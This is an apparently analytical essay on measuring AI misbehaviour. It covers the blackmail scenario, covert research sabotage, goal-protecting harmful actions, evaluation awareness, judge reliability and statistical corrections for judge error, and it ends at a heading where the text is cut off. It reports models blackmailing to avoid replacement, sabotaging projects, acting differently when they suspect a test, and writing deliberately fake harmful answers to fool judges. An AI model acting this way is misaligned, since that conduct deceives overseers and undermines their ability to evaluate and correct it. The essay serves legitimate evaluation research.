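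The emails in the blackmail scenario steer the model by implying that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the resulting rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail someone in the real world, because nobody knows whether they would do it in a less contrived setting.

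They also think that a menacing cover story can make ordinary behaviour look dangerous. Researchers have told models both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down, then reported it as resistance when a model kept going. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Researchers could test for this effect by keeping the structure of the conflict, replacing the threatening story with a dull one, and comparing how often the behaviour occurs.

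The main reply is that a tuned scenario can still prove a behaviour possible, because one verified example is enough, however many drafts came before it. Järviniemi and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to the critique, accept tuning for this purpose. Anthropic also presented its work as a search for failures. It said it knew of no cases in real deployments and listed its changes to the scenario in the main text, although Summerfield and colleagues describe the changes as an admission made in the supplementary materials.

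Both sides seem right, but about different claims. The scenario shows that Opus 4 could blackmail someone without being told to, but the 96% blackmail rate applies only to a situation that the researchers built to produce blackmail. Anthropic notes that real deployments offer more alternatives, and that placing the affair so close to the other key facts may have prompted models to use it.

Like prompts found by searching against one model, tuned scenarios are a poor basis for ranking models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from zero to 12% after a small addition to the prompt, and Anthropic hadn't searched for scenarios that would make Llama in particular fail. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did. Lynch and colleagues developed that scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and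 they warn that another model's low rate may only mean they didn't find the version that would make it fail.

### What the model has to find out for itself

A scenario can state a conflict openly or leave the model to discover it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured the difference on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote 94 conflicts in which the model can preserve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They placed each conflict in three versions of a simulated mailbox with the same messages and tools, with 1,880 runs per version.

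| What the model receives | Runs ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| The relevant messages, and a statement that only the harmful action will preserve the goal | 45.3% |
| The relevant messages only | 25.4% |
| A closed mailbox that the model has to search | 2.8% |

It would be easy to read the 2.8% as evidence that the model usually refuses. To check, Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two parts:

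harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A run reaches a decision if it ends with either the harmful action or a refusal. An early harmful attempt followed by a refusal counts as a refusal. In the closed mailbox, 84% of runs reached no decision. About 17% of the runs that did were harmful, six times the headline rate of 2.8%. A more capable model might find the relevant messages more often, which could raise its failure rate even if it were no more willing to cause harm. The exact figures are uncertain, since 2.8% is only about 53 runs and one of the researchers agreed with the automatic labels in 25 of the 30 runs checked.

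In other versions of the conflicts, the form of the answer also affected how often the model chose the harmful action. When the model received all the facts in one prompt and described its next action in a sentence, it chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time. When it had to choose from a list of five tools, the rate was 73.8%. Slightly fewer answers reached a decision with the list, but the harmful share of those decisions rose from 52% to 85%. These results are for one older model, and another model might respond differently to the same change.

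Separating decisions from non-decisions also helps interpret the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues. A stricter definition of compliance cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because the model declined the task. Under the stricter definition, 75.6% of calls produced no valid label, mostly because the model refused to give one, and six of the 22 labels it did give (27%) were wrong. Refusing was allowed, so 6.7% is still a fair failure rate. Unfinished answers can also hide failures. Opus 4.8's measured rate of wrong labels was 50.0% with a limit of 10,000 tokens, which cut off some answers before the label, and 74.4% (the rate reported above) with a limit of 32,000.

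### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently if an elaborate scenario looks like a test to it. Anthropic examined this by instructing Claude Opus 4, within the blackmail scenario, to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model blackmailed in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation (64.8% of all runs) and 55.1% of those where it stated that the situation was real (21.4% of all runs).

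Anthropic suggests that tests may therefore underestimate misbehaviour in real use. That is possible, but the model's belief was not randomly assigned, so whatever led it to call a situation real in a particular run may also have made blackmail more likely. Its written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its decision. The notice changed the model's behaviour too. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it didn't say whether the situation was real or a test, its overall rate would have been at most 30%, compared with 86% or 96% in the versions without the notice.

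More recent results don't show the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario. It covertly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the results don't suggest that suspicion made it behave better. Lynch and colleagues point out that such small groups are weak evidence either way, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

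Evaluators can tell the model that it is or isn't being tested, instead of relying on what it says about this unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a harmless marker behaviour. A system prompt line saying that the situation was an evaluation made the marker more common, and a line saying that it wasn't reduced the marker almost to zero. Describing the situation as a deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. An evaluator could assign such lines at random in a harm test, but the results would show how the model responds to the statement, which it may not believe.

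Recognizing a test can also distort comparisons between scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflict raised the odds, by at most a factor of two, that the Claude 4.5 models would voice awareness of a test. The measured effect of goal conflict on failures is therefore too small if these models behave better when they suspect a test, and too large if they play along with what the scenario seems designed to elicit. The second possibility deserves some attention because *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic appeared better at detecting signs of a test.

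*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, reports that an outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model said it was being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

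## Choosing the judge, the criterion and the cutoff

After the model answers, the evaluator must decide whether the answer counts as a failure. Researchers often leave this decision to tools that other people built. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 used the judge model's definition, and only five developed their own (a few papers fall into more than one group). The review covers academic papers found in June 2025, so practice in companies may differ.

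### What counts as a failure

The loosest common criterion is non-refusal, under which any answer without a refusal counts. A compliance criterion requires the model to have attempted what the user asked for, and a criterion of plausible harm requires an output that could actually hurt someone. The three answers below, two of them based on examples from Wan and colleagues, would get different labels:

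| Answer | Non-refusal | Compliance | Plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to explain how to make a bomb, then gives a recipe for a sauce | Failure | No failure | No failure |
| Writes malware that doesn't run | Failure | Failure | No failure |
| Asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke and notes that it is false | Failure | Arguable | No failure |

Wan and colleagues used two criteria for their own labels. They counted a response to a severe request, such as one about weapons or hacking, as harmful if the model complied, even if the steps wouldn't work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news, the output had to be capable of causing harm. This is practical, since an annotator can't test a bomb recipe, but the resulting rate combines compliance with severe requests and potentially harmful answers to milder ones.

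Harmful language is a poor substitute for any of these criteria. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can use neutral language. When Wan and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on 1,040 outputs, it flagged three, and none of them were among the 48 that their annotator had labelled as successful attacks.

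Evaluators also need rules for partial and incoherent answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) sorts responses into harmful, partial, refusal and confused, and counts the first two as failures. The researchers disclose that they chose this rule after seeing the judge's results, and also report the stricter rate. Choosing the rule beforehand is safer, because an evaluator who has seen both rates may favour the more striking one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) removes incoherent answers from its rates. If 100 outputs include ten failures and 50 incoherent answers, removing the incoherent ones raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%.

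### Attempted and completed harm

An agent can attempt a harmful action without completing it, either because it fails or because software stops it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models access to a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one version, the software blocked forbidden transfers and the researchers counted attempts. In the other, the transfers went through and the researchers counted completed violations. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% in the first version and a completed violation rate of 41% in the second.

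The researchers conclude that blocking hides many attempted violations, but the gap between attempted and completed violations may come from how they calculated the rates. Their design has 50 runs per model, task category and version, yet they give the sample size for this comparison as 100. If those 100 runs combine both versions, only the 50 unblocked runs could end in a completed violation. The 41 completed violations would then be 82% of those 50 runs, the same as the attempt rate. Equal rates would be unsurprising, because the models ran without randomness and supposedly received the same information in both versions.

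The distinction is still useful, because a bank that blocks large transfers needs the completed rate to estimate its losses and the attempt rate to judge what would happen if the block failed. But "attempt" has no standard meaning. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) counts an agent as attempting a task if, in at least one of three runs, it proceeds without explicitly refusing. This is closer to counting non-refusals than to counting blocked transfers, and many agents score 100% on it.

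*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests phone agents against malicious content planted in apps, counts both partial and completed harm as failures and excludes runs in which the agent was too incompetent to reach the planted content. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, the agent is too incompetent to reach the content in 40, takes a critical step towards harm without completing it in six, and completes the harm in nine. The benchmark's failure rate would be 15 out of 60, or 25%, while the share of all runs that end in completed harm would be 9%.

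### Word filters, classifiers, language models and people

The word filter that Wan and colleagues used looks for 37 refusal phrases. Some of them, such as "never" and "is not", could easily appear in a harmful answer. Filters remain popular because they are free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used one as its main judge for about 215,000 responses, with a language-model judge as a check.

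Classifiers trained on labelled examples tend to do badly on harms outside their categories. A general language model can apply any criterion the evaluator writes down, but its verdict may depend on the wording. People can apply a criterion with more understanding, but they are slow and may not know enough to check an answer.

Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 outputs, 520 from each of two Llama models. Pooling both models shows the errors behind the failure rates:

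| Judge | Counted as failures | False failures | Missed failures | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 68 | 27 | 7 | 85% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 65 | 20 | 3 | 94% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 | 21 | 56% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 58 | 45 | 35 | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 67% | 67% |
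| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 12 | 10 | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scores from 0 to 10, with criteria | 65 | 24 | 7 | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 8 | 9 | 81% | 83% |

The 1-to-5 judge flagged 48 outputs as failures, the same number as the human annotator, but a third of the outputs it flagged were not failures. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the annotator on 92% of outputs but missed nearly three quarters of the failures. Accuracy is not very informative when most outputs are obvious refusals. All eight judges agreed on 928 outputs, but 39 of the 48 human-labelled failures were among the other 112.

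The individual errors also explain why two of the classifiers disagreed about which Llama model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures, mostly answers to requests for misinformation, which made that model look safer. OpenAI Moderation received only the response. It flagged 34 harmless answers from Llama 3. The word filter classed 32 of these as refusals, and most of them were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. Llama 3 looked worse under OpenAI Moderation partly because its refusals mentioned what it was refusing to do.

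One person, the paper's first author, provided all the human labels in this comparison. She could judge whether code might work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The judge that agrees best with her may do so only because its instructions resemble her criterion. The comparison also has only 48 failures, so true positive rates of 79% and 85% differ by three outputs.

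A June 2026 audit used more human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench classifier and three small language-model judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 596 outputs. The precision and true positive rates in the paper imply these counts:

| Judge | Counted as failures | Failure rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
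| Majority of three people | 270 | 45% | | |
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 53% | 97% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% | 6% | 89% |

Gao recommends trained classifiers over language-model judges. But the comparison gave the HarmBench classifier an advantage, because HarmBench's developers built this set of outputs to validate it. The language-model judges were also small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with a written criterion matched the human labels better than the HarmBench classifier did.

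The HarmBench classifier's true positive rate was 97% in Gao's audit, 56% in Wan and colleagues' test, and 88% in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 outputs from another benchmark. A judge's published error rate may not hold in a new study, so an evaluator needs to check the judge on outputs from that study.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also greatly change the measured failure rate. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge the same answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The failure rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 had a higher failure rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one with another (15.0% against 16.8%).

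Most of this variation seems to come from the criterion. On copyright requests, a quarter of the set, the failure rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points between versions, and by at most 5.4 points in any other category. The definition required specific, actionable information that enables the harm, which fits instructions for a crime much better than a passage copied from a novel, so it was unclear how the judge should apply it to copyright requests. Zhang had no human labels and doesn't claim to know which version is most accurate.

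### What moving the cutoff does

A lower cutoff catches more real failures but also lets in more false ones. In this invented example, a judge scores 100 outputs from 1 to 5, and 20 of them are real failures:

| Score | Real failures with this score | Harmless outputs with this score | True positive rate at this cutoff | False positive rate at this cutoff | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
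| 5 | 8 | 1 | 40% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 70% | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 85% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 95% | 25% | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a cutoff of 4, the judge counts 14 real failures and four harmless outputs as failures. The reported rate of 18% is close to the true 20% because the six missed failures and four false ones nearly cancel. They wouldn't cancel if failures were rarer. With 20 real failures in 1,000 outputs, the same cutoff would catch 14 of them and add 49 false ones, so the reported rate would be 6.3% when the true rate is 2%.

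Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In this example the curve rises steeply, from a true positive rate of 40% at a false positive rate of 1.3% to 95% at 25%. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless output, with ties counting half. It is 0.93 here. A judge that scored outputs at random would produce a diagonal line and an AUROC of 0.5.

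The AUROC measures how well the judge ranks outputs, so it doesn't change with the cutoff, but the failure rate does. When Wan and colleagues raised the cutoff on their 1-to-5 judge from 3 to 5, the failure rate fell by more than two thirds, and the judge's agreement with the human labels fell from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.31. With their 0-to-10 judge, the failure rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried, because the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale.

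An evaluator can choose the cutoff on a labelled sample and fix it before the main test, but that cutoff may not work as well for a different target model. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies this problem for detectors that read a model's internal activity. It sets the cutoff to give a chosen false positive rate on one set of harmless inputs, then measures the actual rate on another. An evaluator could test a judge the same way, by setting the cutoff on harmless outputs from one target model and measuring the false positive rate on harmless outputs from another.

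### Are judges close to chance?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges do only slightly better than a coin flip at deciding whether outputs from attacked models are harmful. The researchers ran five attack methods, including plain requests, on four open-weight models. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. The researchers then compared four other judges with the human labels on 2,746 of these outputs, half harmful and half harmless. The judges' accuracy was often near 50%. For one judge on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

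These errors can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, a method that tries many random variations of each request had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. The reversal is plausible because the method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag something harmless. But the correction doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

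The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages must have been swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that the number of outputs falls as the human harm score rises. If so, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the outputs in this sample, and the split is far from the "relatively balanced" one the paper describes.

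The headline claim is too broad, because people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This leaves out most of the obvious refusals, which other judges would probably have labelled correctly. Such a filter can lower AUROC considerably. The invented judge above has an AUROC of 0.93 on all 100 outputs but 0.66 on the 18 to which it gave a 4 or 5. Filtering with a different judge, as the researchers did, should have a weaker effect, so it may not explain results as low as 0.48. But the study can't show how accurate the judges are on all outputs.

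Other studies have found much better agreement. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with the consensus of two raters on 94.8% of 97 outputs, and all five errors were false failures. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* found that GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 97.6% of 250 agent tasks. Either judge could still be near chance on a set of difficult cases. Testing a judge only on difficult cases will understate its overall accuracy, and testing it on a set full of easy refusals may not reveal that it misses most real failures.

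Researchers who label only flagged outputs also can't count the failures that the judge missed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) suggests that there can be many. Two judges checked four million outputs from a small Qwen model, and the researchers labelled samples by hand, including 96 outputs that both judges had passed. Three of the 96 were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million outputs that both judges passed would include about 119,000 failures, four times the roughly 29,000 real failures that at least one judge flagged. An estimate from three outputs is very uncertain, but even at 1%, the low end of the paper's interval, both judges would have missed about 38,000 failures.

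Using several judges helps less than one might hope. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five models judge the same 6,840 attack attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%, and the other three labeled between 58% and 66%. The study counts an attempt as successful only if at least four of the five judges label it harmful. This removes many borderline cases, but most of the judges can still make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous on several requests and still disagreed with the human labels.

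### Style and apologies

Judges may also react to features of an answer that are unrelated to harm. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, in different styles. A person who labelled the rewritten outputs without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels almost perfectly. When the outputs were rewritten to read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. The miss rate also rose for two other classifiers, from 2% to 12% for WildGuard and from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful outputs but flagged more harmless ones. Because only 50 outputs were harmful, the largest of these increases amounts to 12 outputs.

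A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than one that writes lists. Deliberate changes to the outputs can have a larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues surrounded the outputs with harmless text, WildGuard missed every harmful one.

Apologies are a particular problem because they often come with refusals. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language-model judges which of two answers was safer, or whether they were equally safe. The answers were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic version, by a net margin of about 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the version without an apology by 49 points.

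The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers typically changed its win rate by around 6 percentage points, and by 15 at most. Swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points. Order matters only when a judge compares answers, and an evaluator can reduce its effect by running both orders and averaging the results.

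Gao found a large apology effect in judges that score one answer at a time. Adding one sentence of refusal before harmful text changed 39% to 88% of the small language models' correct verdicts to "not harmful", compared with 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. However, a search that used the classifier's internal weights found added text that reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. Ordinary model outputs are unlikely to contain such text, but an attack that optimises against an open classifier might produce it.

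### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

A model can also mislead a judge by appearing to comply. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer harmful requests with deliberately flawed instructions. In one case, QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise two chemicals that don't exist. The researchers gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many often chose to pretend, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did.

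The researchers then told the models to write fake harmful answers and gave those answers to eight judges. All the judges accepted some fakes as real, including two designed to separate compliance from accuracy. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every judge. The original Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attribute this to its general tendency to miss harmful answers.

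Both experiments either gave models the option to pretend or required them to, so they don't show how often models pretend in ordinary tests. Developers have seen it in those tests too, and the paper cites OpenAI and Anthropic documents describing models that appeared to go along with an attack but gave a safe answer.

An answer with deliberately fake instructions is a false failure if the criterion is plausible harm, because the instructions don't work. If the criterion is compliance, an annotator who can't tell a deliberate fake from an honest mistake would probably count it as a failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts incorrect instructions as harmful if the model seems to be trying to comply, so its human labels wouldn't identify the fakes either.

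The researchers could detect fakes with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They checked the method on maths problems, where a deliberately wrong answer is easy to verify. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. These evaluators can instead ask a subject expert to check a sample of the apparent failures, or include tasks with verifiable results, such as code they can run safely in isolation.

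## Correcting a failure rate for judge errors

An evaluator who has hand-checked a sample of outputs knows roughly how often the judge errs and can use those error rates to correct the failure rate. The best-known correction comes from epidemiologists, who have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

### How judge errors change the rate

The outputs that a judge counts as failures are a mixture of real failures that it caught and harmless outputs that it mislabelled. The size of each group depends on the judge's true positive rate (TPR), its false positive rate (FPR) and the true failure rate:

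observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 outputs are real failures, and that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. It flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 495 of the 9,900 harmless outputs. The observed failure rate is 585 in 10,000, or 5.85%, which is almost six times the true rate even though the judge classifies about 95% of the outputs correctly. Its precision is 90/585, or about 15%.

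Judge errors also make progress look smaller. If the true rate had been 2% before a safety update, the observed rate would have been 6.7%. An update that halved the true rate would therefore seem to cut the rate by only an eighth.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the judge's errors cancel when the true failure rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 33% for this judge. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

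### Working backwards to the true rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, which is the true rate. With a more realistic sample of 1,000 outputs, however, the observed rate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The correction divides that margin by 0.85, so the corrected rate is 1% plus or minus 1.7 points. In about one test in nine, the judge would by chance flag fewer than 50 outputs, making the estimate negative. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but that zero doesn't show that the model never fails.

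The 1.7 points also assume that the evaluator knows the TPR and FPR exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from m₁ hand-labelled real failures and m₀ hand-labelled harmless outputs. The variance that Lee and colleagues use includes this uncertainty:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + T² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here F is the observed rate, T is the corrected rate and n is the number of outputs judged. With 100 labels of each kind, the margin in the example grows from 1.7 to 5.3 points. Increasing the number of labelled harmless outputs to 1,000 reduces it to 2.3 points, while labelling more real failures hardly helps, because T² is very small when failures are rare. If the TPR is close to the FPR, the judge barely distinguishes failures from harmless outputs, and the small denominator makes the margin very large.

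It is easy to put the wrong error rates into the formula, which uses missed failures as a share of real failures and false failures as a share of harmless responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a hand-check of 270 responses in which the judge had missed 26 failures and flagged 10 harmless responses. The paper's "false negative rate" of 9.6% and "false positive rate" of 3.7% are shares of all 270 responses. Its precision figure implies about 195 real failures and 75 harmless responses, so both of the rates used in the formula should be about 13%. For a model with an observed failure rate of 20%, the printed figures would give a corrected rate of 19%, and the recalculated ones about 9%.

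The paper also calls its attack success rates conservative lower bounds because the judge missed more failures than it falsely reported. That was the case in the hand-checked sample, where most responses were harmful. But if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the judge overstates any true rate below about 50%.

### How many of 18,444 flagged replies were false?

Error rates measured on other data can give impossible results. In the zero-shot test by Perez and colleagues, the classifier flagged 18,444 of 500,000 chatbot replies, or 3.7%. Its accuracy on its test data was 84.5%. If it had wrongly flagged 15.5% of harmless replies, it would have flagged about 77,000 replies even if none were offensive. With a TPR of 84.5% and an FPR of 15.5%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is −17%.

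The classifier's false positive rate (FPR) on these replies must therefore have been far below its overall error rate. Harmless answers to the generated small talk were probably easier to recognise than those in its test conversations, where people were trying to provoke a chatbot. Even on the test data, accuracy doesn't determine the FPR. Adding the F1 score from the same appendix, which combines precision and TPR, only narrows the FPR to between zero and 34%.

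The number of flagged replies does set a ceiling. Unless the classifier was worse than chance, its FPR on these replies was at most 3.7%. Within that limit, the number of false failures depends almost entirely on the FPR (the table assumes a TPR of 84.5%):

| Assumed FPR | False failures among the 18,444 | Share false | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,400 | 13% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 4,800 | 26% | 3.2% |
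| 2% | 9,800 | 53% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 14,900 | 81% | 0.8% |
| 3.7% | All | 100% | 0% |

The last row is not realistic, since some of the replies that Perez and colleagues print are plainly offensive. But the published figures don't show which of the other rows is correct. Hand-checking 200 randomly chosen flagged replies would have given the false share to within about seven percentage points.

A quirk of the classifier's training data may have kept the FPR low. People always spoke first in those conversations, so the odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the even-numbered ones. The classifier learned this pattern and flagged 3.5 times as many of the generated questions as of the replies, until the researchers put "Hello" before each question to move it to an even-numbered turn. The chatbot's replies were already in even-numbered turns, so the classifier probably flagged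 fewer harmless replies but missed more offensive ones.

### Hand labels from the same outputs

Evaluators can avoid estimating the TPR and FPR by hand-checking a random sample of the outputs under test. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this sample to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it:

corrected rate = share flagged − (share flagged in the sample − share of real failures in the sample)

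A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and weights the judge's verdicts according to how informative they are. With a poor judge, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is almost the plain average of the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples, provided that the hand-labelled sample is random. Their formulas give these margins for the judge above, with a true rate of 1%, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 hand-labelled ones:

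| Method | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 |
| PPI | 3.4 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 1.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.3 |

These margins are rough, since 200 outputs would contain only about two real failures. Still, an evaluator would do better here by ignoring the judge than by using either of the simpler corrections. Lee and colleagues give a general condition for this, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on failures and harmless outputs and has judged an unlimited number of outputs. The Rogan-Gladen estimate then beats the human labels alone only if the judge's accuracy is above about 85% when the true failure rate is 50%, or above 99% when the true rate is 1%.

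Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator, because evaluators can use it with old labels. Suppose the evaluator hand-labelled outputs from an earlier model that failed 20% of the time. The judge would have flagged 22% of those outputs, an average error of two points. Subtracting two points from the new model's flagged rate of 5.85% gives 3.85%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%, while Rogan-Gladen still gives 1%. But Rogan-Gladen is only right if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both models.

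When there are few human labels, the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) may help. It finds the failure rate, TPR and FPR that best explain both the human labels and the judge's verdicts, while restricting the TPR and FPR to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimates the rates separately for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

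Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts these methods into hypothesis tests for that purpose.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

A judge can make two equally safe models appear to have different failure rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems with a true failure rate of 50%, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%.

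These figures determine the judge's error rates. At a true rate of 50%, accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 80% means the TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.60. The observed rate is the average of the TPR and the FPR, so the TPR and FPR add up to 0.92 for system A and 1.20 for system B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
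| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed failure rate | 46% | 60% |

An evaluator who pooled the labels from both systems would estimate a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. Correcting both observed rates with these values gives 38% and 62%. The false gap grows from 14 points to 23 because the correction divides it by the TPR minus the FPR, which is 0.60.

This happens with real judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. Errors can also differ between attacks. Attacks that add meaningless text to a prompt may produce more confused answers, which common judges tend to count as successes. In another study they cite, the judge flagged responses that consisted only of technical markers, such as the end-of-text marker, until the researchers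 filtered them out.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what pooling does to a comparison whose correct result is known. The task was answering biology questions, so the rates are shares of correct answers and not of failures, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these differences:

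| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made this much worse. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its estimate was three times too large.

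Fiedler recommends calculating TPR − FPR for each model before correcting anything. Here it was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3, a clear warning against using the same correction for both. A shared correction can still mislead when the difference between models is small. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in TPR − FPR included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Lee and colleagues are right that old labels can be reused if the judge's errors stay the same, but an evaluator needs fresh labels for each model to check whether they do.

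### False failures accumulate over attempts

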